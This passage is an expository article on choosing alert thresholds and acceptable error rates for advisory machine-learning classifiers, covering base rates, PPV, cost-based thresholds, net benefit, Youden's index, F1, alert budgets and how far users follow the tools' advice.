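# Error-rate thresholds for machine-learning advisory tools, and when users follow the advice

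## What errors does an advisory classifier make?

An advisory classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes and gives the result to a person, who makes the decision. For example, it might mark a suspicious region on a mammogram for a radiologist or warn a programmer that a change may contain a bug. People have to decide how suspicious a case must look before the tool issues an alert, and whether the tool makes few enough mistakes to be worth using. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals, supplies much of the vocabulary for these decisions. Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with machines, have produced much of the evidence on how people take the advice.

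An advisory tool, unlike a system that acts alone, relies on a person to act on its output. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, summarises its four stages as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An advisory classifier does the analysis and leaves the choice and the action to its user. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), who build models for a children's hospital in Toronto, note in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* that some outputs can take effect directly, such as re-ordering a radiology queue, though they expect many models only to inform clinicians. Software that re-orders the queue by itself puts every misclassified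 scan in the wrong place, whereas a clinician who reads the output first may catch the mistake or may overrule a correct result.

### From a score to an alert

To reach a yes or no, a classifier usually computes a score that tends to be higher for real cases than for harmless ones. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, show how a score becomes an answer, using a glaucoma test based only on fluid pressure in the eye. In their invented population, every eye below 10 is healthy and every eye above 40 has glaucoma, but the two groups overlap in between. The clinic picks a threshold and counts any reading at or above it as positive. A threshold of 20 catches 90% of the people with glaucoma but also flags half of the healthy ones. Raising it to 35 flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with the disease. No threshold eliminates both errors,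 because readings between 10 and 40 come from both groups.

A machine-learning model combines many inputs into one score. That score is often meant to be a probability, in which case it matters whether the model is calibrated, meaning that 20% of the cases scored 0.2 turn out to be real. A model can rank cases correctly without being calibrated. For example, halving every score of a calibrated model preserves the ranking, but a patient scored 0.2 now has a 40% risk. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, treats calibration separately from the choice of threshold and warns that a badly calibrated model can do harm even when it separates sick from healthy patients very well.

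### Four outcomes

With a threshold set, every case has one of four outcomes. An alert on a real case is a hit, and silence on a real case is a miss. An alert on a harmless case is a false alarm, and silence on a harmless case is a correct silence (known in signal detection theory as a correct rejection).

Take a tool that screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present, is 1%. Here is what happens at two settings of the threshold, a lower one (A) and a higher one (B):

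| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Correct silences | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Sensitivity: hits ÷ all real cases | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity: correct silences ÷ all harmless cases | 95% | 99% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): hits ÷ all alerts | 15.4% | 41.4% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV): correct silences ÷ all silences | 99.9% | 99.7% |

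Sensitivity and specificity are the proportions of actual positives and actual negatives that the tool classifies correctly, while PPV and NPV are the proportions of its positive and negative outputs that are correct. A user looking at an alert knows the tool's output but not the truth, so the relevant measure is PPV.

Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 cases that the tool gets right, is a poor guide here. It is about 95% for setting A and 98.7% for setting B. A tool that never issued an alert would score higher, at 99%, but would miss everyone it was meant to find. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026), a guide for clinicians, makes the same point about accuracy figures in screening for rare conditions.

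### Moving the threshold and improving the model

Raising the threshold from A to B removes 396 false alarms and adds 20 misses. Changing the threshold can only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. A lower threshold finds more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

In a longer paper of the same year, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets and his co-authors give an example from mammography. Suppose a radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches .05 catches 80% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to .02 raises these rates to 95% and 50%. Because far more women are healthy than have cancer, the extra false alarms greatly outnumber the extra cancers found. Among 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and sends 2,970 more healthy women for further tests. Whether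 that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

A better model can reduce both misses and false alarms, because it makes the two groups overlap less. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists rated mammograms on a checklist written by specialists. A statistical rule turned the ratings into a probability of cancer, and the radiologists then made their own call, becoming as accurate as the specialists. In the running example, a model with A's sensitivity of 90% and B's specificity of 99% would produce 10 misses and 99 false alarms, the lower of the A and B counts for each error, with a PPV of 47.6%.

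Signal detection theory has a measure for telling the two kinds of change apart. It is written d′, and it is the distance between the average score of real cases and that of harmless cases, counted in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model is guessing. Setting A gives 2.93 and setting B gives 2.85, so the two are very nearly the same model with the threshold in different places, while the improved model comes out at 3.61. (Confusingly, the human-factors literature often calls d′ "sensitivity" too. Here the word always means the share of real cases that trigger an alert.)

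### Why most alerts are false when the condition is rare

Setting A wrongly flags only 5% of harmless cases, but about 85% of its alerts are false because there are 9,900 harmless cases and only 100 real ones. It therefore raises 495 false alerts, and even if it caught every real case, it would raise only 100 correct ones.

Bayes' theorem puts this compactly if the quantities are odds:

right alerts : false alerts = (real cases : harmless cases) × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

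For setting A the last term is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so an alert multiplies the odds of a real case by 18. That is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, which is still far below even. At this base rate, a tool with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its alerts to be right. In a population where 10% of cases are real, setting A would have a PPV of 67% with the same model and threshold.

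People, including physicians, often give a test's sensitivity when asked for its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have it, but someone who confuses the two measures would answer 80%. Aircraft inspection has the same difficulty. A missed crack in a wing can kill a planeload of people, which is a reason to set a low threshold, but Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that a low threshold produces an unworkable number of false positives.

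The base rate also matters when interpreting experiments. Schuler notes that hazards are usually rare in the world and that researchers make them more common in the laboratory. His example has 100 events, 40 of them real, with 32 hits, 8 misses, 24 false alarms and 36 correct silences, which gives a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 60% and a PPV of 57%. With 10,000 cases, 100 of them real, the same detector would give 80 hits and 3,960 false alarms, a PPV of 2%. If a participant sensibly acts on most alerts in the first situation, we still know little about what they would do in the second.

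### Trust, and what people do

Everything so far describes the tool. What happens to the case depends on the user as well. Someone who acts on a random half of setting A's alerts catches 45 of the 100 real cases, fewer than the 70 that setting B gives to someone who acts on all of them. (How PPV itself changes people's willingness to respond is a separate question.)

How much users say they trust a tool is an imperfect measure of whether they follow its advice. In the influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose, whereas following advice is a behaviour. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator who trusts a system may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because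 using it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See also use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, which is unrelated to calibrated scores.

The measured link between people's trust in automation and their use of it is weak. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between trust ratings and how much people used or followed automation. The average was .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences between people. Individual results ranged from −.23 to .71, but the .71 came from an experiment with six participants, so the spread is partly noise. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), adds that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Improving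 a tool therefore tends to raise both trust and use, but how much a person trusts the tool is a poor predictor of whether they will follow it.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, got a similar result with 17 military aviators. The aviators performed simulated cockpit tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, and their questionnaire answers did not predict how they used the automation. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but the result fits the larger pattern.

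*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance on silence is taking no action because the tool has given no alert. Human-factors papers call the second response simply "reliance", but other authors use that word for following advice of any kind, and Ranes and colleagues use it for the time the automation was switched on. The distinction first appeared in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which students used a warning indicator to help them look for a visual signal. The students adjusted only partly to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

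Users can often also cross-check, which means looking at the underlying evidence before following or rejecting the advice. Schuler's examples include checking a photo or video feed and going to look in person. Cross-checking takes time, and it makes compliance rates harder to interpret, because two users who each act on 80% of alerts have the same compliance rate even if one checks every alert and the other checks none.

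Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A compliance rate alone doesn't measure either. In setting A, a user who acts on all 585 alerts follows wrong advice 495 times, while a user who accepts all 9,415 silences follows wrong advice 10 times. (Acting on every alert may still be a good policy if acting means a quick second look.) *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, therefore calls for measuring both how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

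Von Felten and colleagues also use a stricter way of counting, taken from earlier work. Participants decide alone, see the advice, then decide again. Over-reliance means starting out right and switching to the tool's wrong answer, and under-reliance means starting out wrong and sticking to it against correct advice. The method excludes cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it leaves out cases that matter in practice, such as a radiologist who would have missed a tumour anyway and is reassured when the tool flags nothing. Published rates of over-reliance can therefore differ because studies define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies with objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately, but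 no agreement on which measure to use. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so their results may not apply to professionals.

### The threshold and the acceptance criterion

People often call two different numbers "thresholds". One is the threshold that determines which cases trigger an alert. The other is the acceptance criterion, the performance a tool must show to be put into use or kept in use.

At their hospital, Yan and colleagues treat choosing a threshold and deciding whether the model is good enough to use as separate steps. They first show clinicians a table of what each candidate threshold would mean in practice. In a hypothetical example with 930 cases over ten months, 205 of them real, a threshold of 0.192 gives 494 alerts, of which 154 are right. A threshold of 0.586 gives 72 alerts, of which 39 are right, and misses the other 166 real cases. The lower threshold produces about 49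 alerts a month and the higher one about 7. A team that cannot respond to 49 may be better off with fewer. The chosen model then runs in a silent trial, where it makes predictions on live data but clinicians don't see them. It goes into use only if the clinical team judges its performance good enough. Later, the team may set a minimum sensitivity or positive predictive value below which the model needs adjusting.

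The criterion can determine the threshold. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* (2026) evaluates a model that predicts deaths from a light-based pulse reading. The researchers required a sensitivity of at least 80% and set the threshold to meet it. A criterion may also cover problems that changing the threshold cannot fix. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide to prediction models in cancer care, argues that a model is not ready for the clinic if it ranks patients well but is poorly calibrated and does no more good than existing practice.

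Sometimes no threshold meets all of a user's requirements. Suppose a hospital wants the tool in the running example to reach 80% sensitivity and a PPV of 40%. Setting A fails on PPV and setting B fails on sensitivity. A threshold between them that gives exactly 80% sensitivity would produce roughly 200 false alarms, for a PPV below 30%, and any lower threshold would reduce the PPV further. The hospital has to find a better model, use the tool on a population with a higher base rate, or change its requirements.

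## How do the costs of errors set the threshold?

Anyone who asks for 80% sensitivity and a PPV of 40% has made a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, usually without stating it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate the threshold from that judgement.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a calibrated score gives a case a probability p of being real. If the tool alerts and the user acts, there is a 1 − p chance that the action was unnecessary, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. If the tool stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Alerting is cheaper when

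p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to express either in money. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the tool should alert when the predicted probability is above 1/11, or 9.1%. If a miss is as bad as 50, it should alert above 1/51, or 2.0%. The threshold is 50% only if the two errors are equally bad.

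*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same result from the profit of treating someone who has the disease and the loss from treating someone who doesn't. This version shows more clearly that C_miss measures how much worse off a real case is when missed than when caught. An untreatable disease may have a C_miss close to zero, however deadly it is, because finding it changes little. Similarly, C_FA measures how much worse it is to respond needlessly than to leave a harmless case alone.

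In the running example, if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, setting A's errors are equivalent to 495 + 10 × 10 = 595 false alarms and setting B's to 99 + 30 × 10 = 399, so B is better. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, A's total is 995 and B's is 1,599, so A is better. B produces 396 fewer false alarms than A but 20 more misses, so the two settings are equally good when a miss is as bad as 396 ÷ 20 = 19.8 false alarms.

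The base rate doesn't appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it. It matters, though, when comparing settings by their sensitivity and specificity. If 10% of the 10,000 cases were real instead of 1%, B would avoid only 360 false alarms compared with A and cause 200 more misses. A would then be better whenever a miss was more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What the rule assumes

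If the score isn't calibrated, the threshold will be wrong. With the halved scores described earlier and a threshold of 9.1%, the tool wouldn't alert the user until the true risk reached 18.2%. The rule also assumes that the user acts on every alert and does nothing without one. Users who ignore some alerts, or ignore more of them as false alarms accumulate, will benefit less from a low threshold than the calculation implies.

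*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes software that estimates every five minutes whether a cardiac intensive-care patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Boulanger illustrates the rule by treating a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 17%, and then lists ways the real situation differs. The costs vary between patients, since a missed deterioration probably does more harm to someone with little physiological reserve. The five-minute windows are also not separate decisions, because a patient who gets worse for an hour could set off a dozen alerts that need only one response. At a threshold that caught 90% of the windows preceding an event, merging repeated alerts into episodes reduced them from 21.2 to 2.11 per patient per day. Assigning the full cost of a false alarm to every window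 could therefore exaggerate the burden about tenfold.

Boulanger also warns that a threshold from one hospital may fail at another, even if the score stays calibrated, partly because the event rate differs. That is true of a threshold chosen to reach a particular sensitivity, but one derived from the costs of errors needs to change only if those costs do, provided the score is calibrated at the new hospital.

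### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express the same trade-off as net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of hits ("true positives"), FP the number of false alarms ("false positives"), N the number of cases and p the threshold probability. If p comes from the expected-cost rule, then p/(1 − p) equals C_FA ÷ C_miss. Multiplying by it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of hits, which the formula then subtracts from the real ones. The idea is old: *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to a formula by Peirce, the American philosopher.

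If one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, setting A has a net benefit of 0.0090 − 0.0495 × 0.1 = 0.00405. This makes it as good as a tool that finds 40.5 real cases in 10,000 and never raises a false alarm. The table compares both settings with never alerting and with alerting on every case.

| | Miss = 10 false alarms | Miss = 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a calibrated score | 9.1% | 2.0% |
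| Total cost, setting A | 595 | 995 |
| Total cost, setting B | 399 | 1,599 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 cases, setting A | 40.5 | 80.1 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 cases, setting B | 60.1 | 68.0 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 cases, never alerting | 0 | 0 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 cases, always alerting | −890 | −98 |

Net benefit and total cost always rank the options in the same order. Total cost is C_miss × (number of real cases − net benefit in hits), so for setting A at a ratio of 10 it is 10 × (100 − 40.5) = 595. The advantage of net benefit is that a score below zero shows that a tool does more harm than having no tool and taking no action.

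Using a test can also be worse than acting on everybody. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) imagine 100 men with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to look for prostate cancer. Of these men, 25 have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the 100, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. A urologist who would biopsy no more than 10 men to find one such cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so a missed cancer counts as nine false alarms. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25% − 75% ÷ 9 = 16.7%. Biopsying only the men with a positive marker has a net benefit of 22% − 50% ÷ 9 = 16.4%. By this urologist's standard, using the marker is slightly worse than the current practice of biopsying everyone, although it would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy. Nobody could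 tell this from the marker's sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) alone.

Vickers and colleagues also subtract the burden of an expensive or invasive test. For example, a doctor who would do at most 30 perfectly accurate MRI scans to find one cancer should subtract 1/30 from the net benefit of any model that needs a scan.

### Decision curves

A decision curve shows how a model's net benefit changes with the threshold probability. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced it as a way to evaluate a model without collecting separate data on costs. They assume that the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs the two errors. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

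To draw the curve for a model, the analyst picks a threshold probability, counts everyone at or above it as positive, and calculates the net benefit from the resulting hits and false alarms. The threshold both determines who counts as positive and sets the weight on false alarms. The analyst repeats this across a range of thresholds and adds a curve for treating everyone and a flat line at zero for treating nobody. For someone with a given threshold, the best option is the one with the highest curve at that point on the horizontal axis.

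Settings A and B are fixed, so only the weight changes. Below a threshold probability of about 0.1%, alerting on every case is best. From there to 4.8%, A is best, and from 4.8% to 41.4%, B is best. Above 41.4%, not using the tool is best, because even B's alerts are right only 41.4% of the time.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, plotted a curve for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy because of raised PSA, 192 of whom had cancer. Using the model was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying nobody at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers thought that most men's thresholds would be between 10% and 40%. Few men would wait for a 50% risk, since that would mean regarding an unnecessary biopsy as just as bad as a missed cancer. The model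 was therefore the best choice for nearly any man, so nobody had to settle on one correct threshold. The imaginary marker from the 2016 paper does less well, because it improves on biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%, which leaves out more cautious patients, whose thresholds are lower.

The method can show that an established model performs poorly. Vickers and colleagues cite a British comparison of two models for predicting cardiovascular disease, in which the well-known Framingham model had zero or negative net benefit at a widely used threshold. But a decision curve can overstate a model's net benefit if the analyst draws it with the data used to build the model. According to the 2008 paper, a model fitted to 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the condition, will typically appear to separate sick from healthy patients moderately well.

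### Youden's index and F1

Many developers pick a threshold by maximising a summary statistic instead. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which works out as

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where FN is the number of misses ("false negatives"). In the running example, Youden's index is 0.85 for setting A and 0.69 for setting B, while F1 is 0.26 for A and 0.52 for B. A developer who maximises Youden's index will choose A, and one who maximises F1 will choose B. Neither developer has to ask anyone what a miss costs, but both have effectively assumed an answer.

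Youden's index weights misses against false alarms according to the base rate. With 100 real cases and 9,900 harmless ones, each miss lowers sensitivity by 1/100 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,900, so a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. Smits (2010) proves in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that maximising the index treats a miss as (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate times as costly as a false alarm, so the two errors have equal weight only when half of all cases are real.

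Youden's index gives equal weight to the two error rates, not to individual errors. Youden's original paper, however, described it as treating both errors as equally undesirable, and researchers still repeat this. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats it too, but also warns that the weighting rarely fits clinical needs.

Smits gives an example with 120 people and a test with three possible cut-offs. The sensitivity and specificity of each cut-off are the same whether 25% or 75% of the people are ill, so Youden's index is highest at the middle one in both cases. Using the index therefore amounts to treating one miss as equal to three false alarms when 25% are ill, and one false alarm as equal to three misses when 75% are. Someone who considers the errors equally bad should use the highest cut-off in the first group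 and the middle one in the second. Smits points out that an oncologist is unlikely to consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women just because more men have the disease. Smits objects to using the index by default, but defends it in some settings, such as screening for a rare disease, where a positive result may only send someone to a doctor and a heavy weight on misses is therefore reasonable.

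When a threshold is chosen to maximise F1, the implied cost ratio depends on how good the model is. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for a calibrated score the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the model can reach. If that maximum is F, a miss counts as (2 − F) ÷ F false alarms. A miss therefore counts as 1.5 false alarms for a model that reaches an F1 of 0.8 (a threshold of 40%), and as 9 for a weaker model that reaches only 0.2 (a threshold of 10%). A hospital that replaced the weaker model with the stronger one and maximised F1 each time would cut the weight it gives a miss by a factor of six, even if its view of the harm had not changed.

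Lipton and colleagues also show that if a model can't tell the cases apart at all, alerting on every case gives the highest expected F1, no matter how rare the condition is. Even with a useful model, whether to alert on one case to maximize expected F1 depends on the other cases in its batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 should trigger an alert if it is the most suspicious in the batch, but not if it arrives with many cases at 0.5, because the threshold is then about 1/3. Under the expected-cost rule, the decision depends only on the case's own probability and the costs of errors.

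In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on one model. They used records from 9,786 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. Each day, the model estimated the patient's risk of dying in the unit within 48 hours. About 4.5% of the 24-hour blocks in patients' stays preceded such a death.

| | Highest Youden's index | Highest F1 |
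|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 73.7% | 97.4% |
| PPV | 13.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of stay-days with an alarm | 29.0% | 4.5% |
| Alarms per day in a 10-bed unit | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The F1 result fits the theorem well. The table's figures give an F1 of 0.44, and half of that is 22%, close to the 20.0% the researchers found. The Youden result fits less well, since for a perfectly calibrated score the maximum should fall at the base rate, about 4.5%. Sensitivity plus specificity often changes little near its peak, so chance alone can move the best threshold far.

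Britsch and colleagues considered the alarm rate unacceptably high at the 2.1% threshold and the sensitivity too low at the 20.0% threshold. They kept both thresholds and sorted patients into low, intermediate and high risk, but someone must still decide what to do about the intermediate group. That group contained 7,409 stay-days in the test data, and the published rates imply that about 590 of these preceded a death. Alerting on the whole group would therefore add roughly 12 false alarms for every extra death predicted, which is worthwhile if missing a death is worse than 12 false alarms. How bad a miss is depends on what an alert could change, since correctly predicting a death helps only if the staff can prevent it or would care for the patient differently.

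### Limits set by staff capacity

The expected-cost rule puts no limit on how many alerts the tool may raise, but the people who answer them have limited time. One measure of the workload is the number needed to alert (NNA), the average number of alerts per real case found, which is 1 ÷ PPV. The NNA is 6.5 for setting A and 2.4 for setting B.

Yan and colleagues show clinicians at the Toronto children's hospital a table that includes thresholds aimed at an NNA of 2 and an NNA of 3, and one that maximises Youden's index. In the hypothetical example described earlier, the threshold was 0.586 for an NNA of 2, 0.182 for an NNA of 3, and 0.192 for Youden's index. The 0.182 threshold produced 520 alerts, of which 162 were right.

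Yan and colleagues suggest how a team might choose a threshold for a model that predicts deaths and recommends a palliative-care consultation with each alert. When specialists are scarce, the team may want an NNA of 2, even though this means many misses. Alternatively, the patient's own doctors could first check whether the patient needs supportive care and call the specialist only if so. The team could then set a lower threshold, though the doctors would have more alerts to handle. In the expected-cost rule, this extra step lowers C_FA because a false alarm leads to a short review instead of a specialist's visit. Changing what happens after an alert can therefore move the best threshold as much as any change to the model.

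Because NNA is an average over all alerts, it can make a low threshold look better than it is. About one in 6.5 of A's alerts is correct, but many of the correct ones come from cases far above the threshold. A raises 416 more alerts than B, and only 20 of these, or about one in 21, are correct. A team considering a move from B to A is therefore deciding whether to answer about 21 more alerts for each additional case it finds.

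An alert budget instead limits the total number of alerts. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose that developers agree on a budget with the clinical team before they train the model. Their example is a 20-bed intensive-care unit where software scores every patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, the unit gets six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year, and at a PPV of 20% roughly five of the six need no action. If the staff will tolerate only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger an alert, and the PPV must be at least 33%. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are only an illustration and that each unit should set its own.

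An alert budget also limits sensitivity. If 4% of the 120 scorings preceded a real deterioration and each needed its own alert, there would be about five to find every day, and even a perfect tool limited to two alerts a day would miss more than half of them. It is therefore worth calculating the threshold from costs as well. If a hospital considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms but has staff for only 200 alerts per 10,000 cases, it has to use setting B, with its 169 alerts, although A would be better. The total cost of errors rises from 995 to 1,599, equivalent to about 12 more misses, and the hospital can compare that increase with the cost of hiring more staff.

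Li, Iscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, prioritized PPV for similar reasons. Their model identifies emergency patients who may be eligible for a trial of support for doctors starting patients on buprenorphine, a medication for opioid addiction. Staff had limited time to check eligibility and emergency clinicians already receive many alerts, so the researchers chose a threshold that would keep false alarms rare. Physicians reviewed a sample of charts and found that 89.3% of the flagged patients had the disorder. The model flagged 28,284 of 866,569 eligible visits to three emergency departments in 2025, or about 77 a day. The tradeoff was an estimated sensitivity of only 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.64).

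A set of simple rules catches some of the patients whom the model misses. For example, an alert also appears if an ambulance crew gave naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, or if the patient has a high score for withdrawal symptoms. Even so, the choice suits a trial better than it would suit a treatment programme. A trial needs enough eligible patients, whereas a programme that wants to treat everyone with the disorder loses something with each person it overlooks. In a retrospective test, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.15 raised sensitivity from 55% to 97% and reduced PPV from 94.5% to 68.7%, which amounts to about one extra false alarm for each extra hit. (That test counted as positive only patients with more than 250 diagnosis codes for opioid use disorder in their records, so the trade would probably be less favourable in ordinary use.)

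### When the costs are unknown or disputed

One objection is that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Boulanger knows of no empirical estimate of the cost ratio for deterioration alerts in cardiac intensive care and offers the ratio of five only as an illustration. People may also disagree about the costs because they bear different ones, as when the patient suffers from a miss but the nurse has to answer the false alarms.

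This is less damaging than it sounds, because choosing between two thresholds often requires only a rough idea of the cost ratio. If everyone involved in the running example puts the cost of a miss somewhere between 25 and 100 false alarms, they should choose A even if they disagree on the exact figure. If their answers run from 10 to 50, the disagreement matters, because the range includes the break-even point of 19.8. Knowing which error is more important to avoid, which Smits says is enough, would not settle the choice in that case. Someone who says 10 should choose B and someone who says 50 should choose A, although both think misses are worse. Both would be better off with the improved model from the previous section, which has A's sensitivity and B's specificity and so beats both settings at any cost ratio.

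Clinicians can also supply a rough range for the threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend asking how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer, and they give an example of a urologist's answer. The urologist would do at most about 10, which gives a threshold of 10%, but some colleagues would go down to 6% or 7%. The urologist argues that nobody with a cancer risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. Some older patients, or those who dislike medical procedures, might want a biopsy only if their risk is 15%, but few would refuse one if it were above 20%. The resulting range is 5% to 20%, or between 19 and 4 unnecessary biopsies per cancer.

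The argument about infection is weak because it compares the chances of two harms but not their severity. If a missed high-grade cancer is much worse than an infection, a biopsy could be worthwhile at a risk below 4%. The question about the number of biopsies per cancer has to be about a group of men who all have the same risk. A doctor who thinks of the average over all biopsies, including those of men at very high risk, will name too few biopsies per cancer and set the threshold too high.

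The range of thresholds can reflect patients' preferences, or doctors can use separate thresholds for different patients. UroToday's *AUA 2017* (2017), a report on a lecture by Vickers, gives the example of accepting 4 unnecessary biopsies per high-risk cancer in older men and 20 in younger, healthy ones. These correspond to thresholds of 20% and 4.8%. Vickers and colleagues argue that if doctors can't name even a rough range, a predicted risk has no clinical use because they have nothing to compare it with.

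An existing threshold also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm: if the score is calibrated and the threshold is p, a miss is as bad as (1 − p) ÷ p false alarms. If the scores in the running example follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a case exactly on A's threshold has about a 1.7% chance of being real, and a case on B's has about a 12% chance. Choosing A therefore means acting as if a miss were as bad as about 58 false alarms, compared with about 8 for B.

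Comparing two thresholds gives a limit on the ratio even if the score isn't calibrated. In the children's hospital example, moving from 0.192 to 0.586 avoids 307 false alarms and causes 115 extra misses. A team that prefers 0.586 therefore treats a miss as less bad than 2.7 false alarms. It might accept that if each alert takes up a scarce specialist's time, but it should know it is making that trade-off.

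Sometimes the implied ratio shows that a threshold is a mistake. Boulanger's software originally had a fixed threshold of 0.72, which nobody had derived from data. On a calibrated score, this threshold treats one false alarm as worse than two missed deteriorations, and in one test it caught only 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. The documentation described 0.72 as the value that maximised F1, but Lipton and colleagues' theorem shows that such a threshold can never exceed 0.5 for a calibrated score. Boulanger now calculates the threshold from the model's scores. The threshold with the highest F1 was 0.153, which makes a miss about as bad as 5.5 false alarms.

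## What error rate will users accept?

A developer can use users' judgement to decide what error rate is acceptable, rather than working out the consequences of each error. The developer can ask users how accurate the tool must be, or put it into use and see whether they act on its advice.

### Asking about imaginary tools

*How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) presents a survey for developers who don't know whether their classifier is good enough. The survey describes an application and gives an imaginary record of its performance, in counts instead of percentages. For example, an electricity monitor correctly reports 8 of the 10 times you used your clothes dryer, and twice reports the dryer when a different appliance was running. Respondents rate on seven-point scales how acceptable the accuracy is, how useful the system would be and how likely they would be to start using it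 within six months. Each application has 16 such records, which combine four levels of sensitivity with four levels of positive predictive value (PPV), all between 50% and 100%.

Of the 50 participants, 26 rated three tools: the electricity monitor, an app that locates colleagues in an office, and a home alarm that texts the owner when a stranger enters alone. The other 24 rated the same alarm and a version that calls the police.

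Kay and colleagues then looked for a formula that would predict from PPV and sensitivity whether someone would find the accuracy acceptable. They tried three kinds of weighted average, including the harmonic mean used in the F1 score. The geometric mean fitted best:

score = PPV^α × sensitivity^(1 − α),

where α is the weight on PPV. At 0.5 the two count equally, and below 0.5 sensitivity counts for more. An increase of 0.01 in the score typically raised the odds that someone would accept the tool by about 20%.

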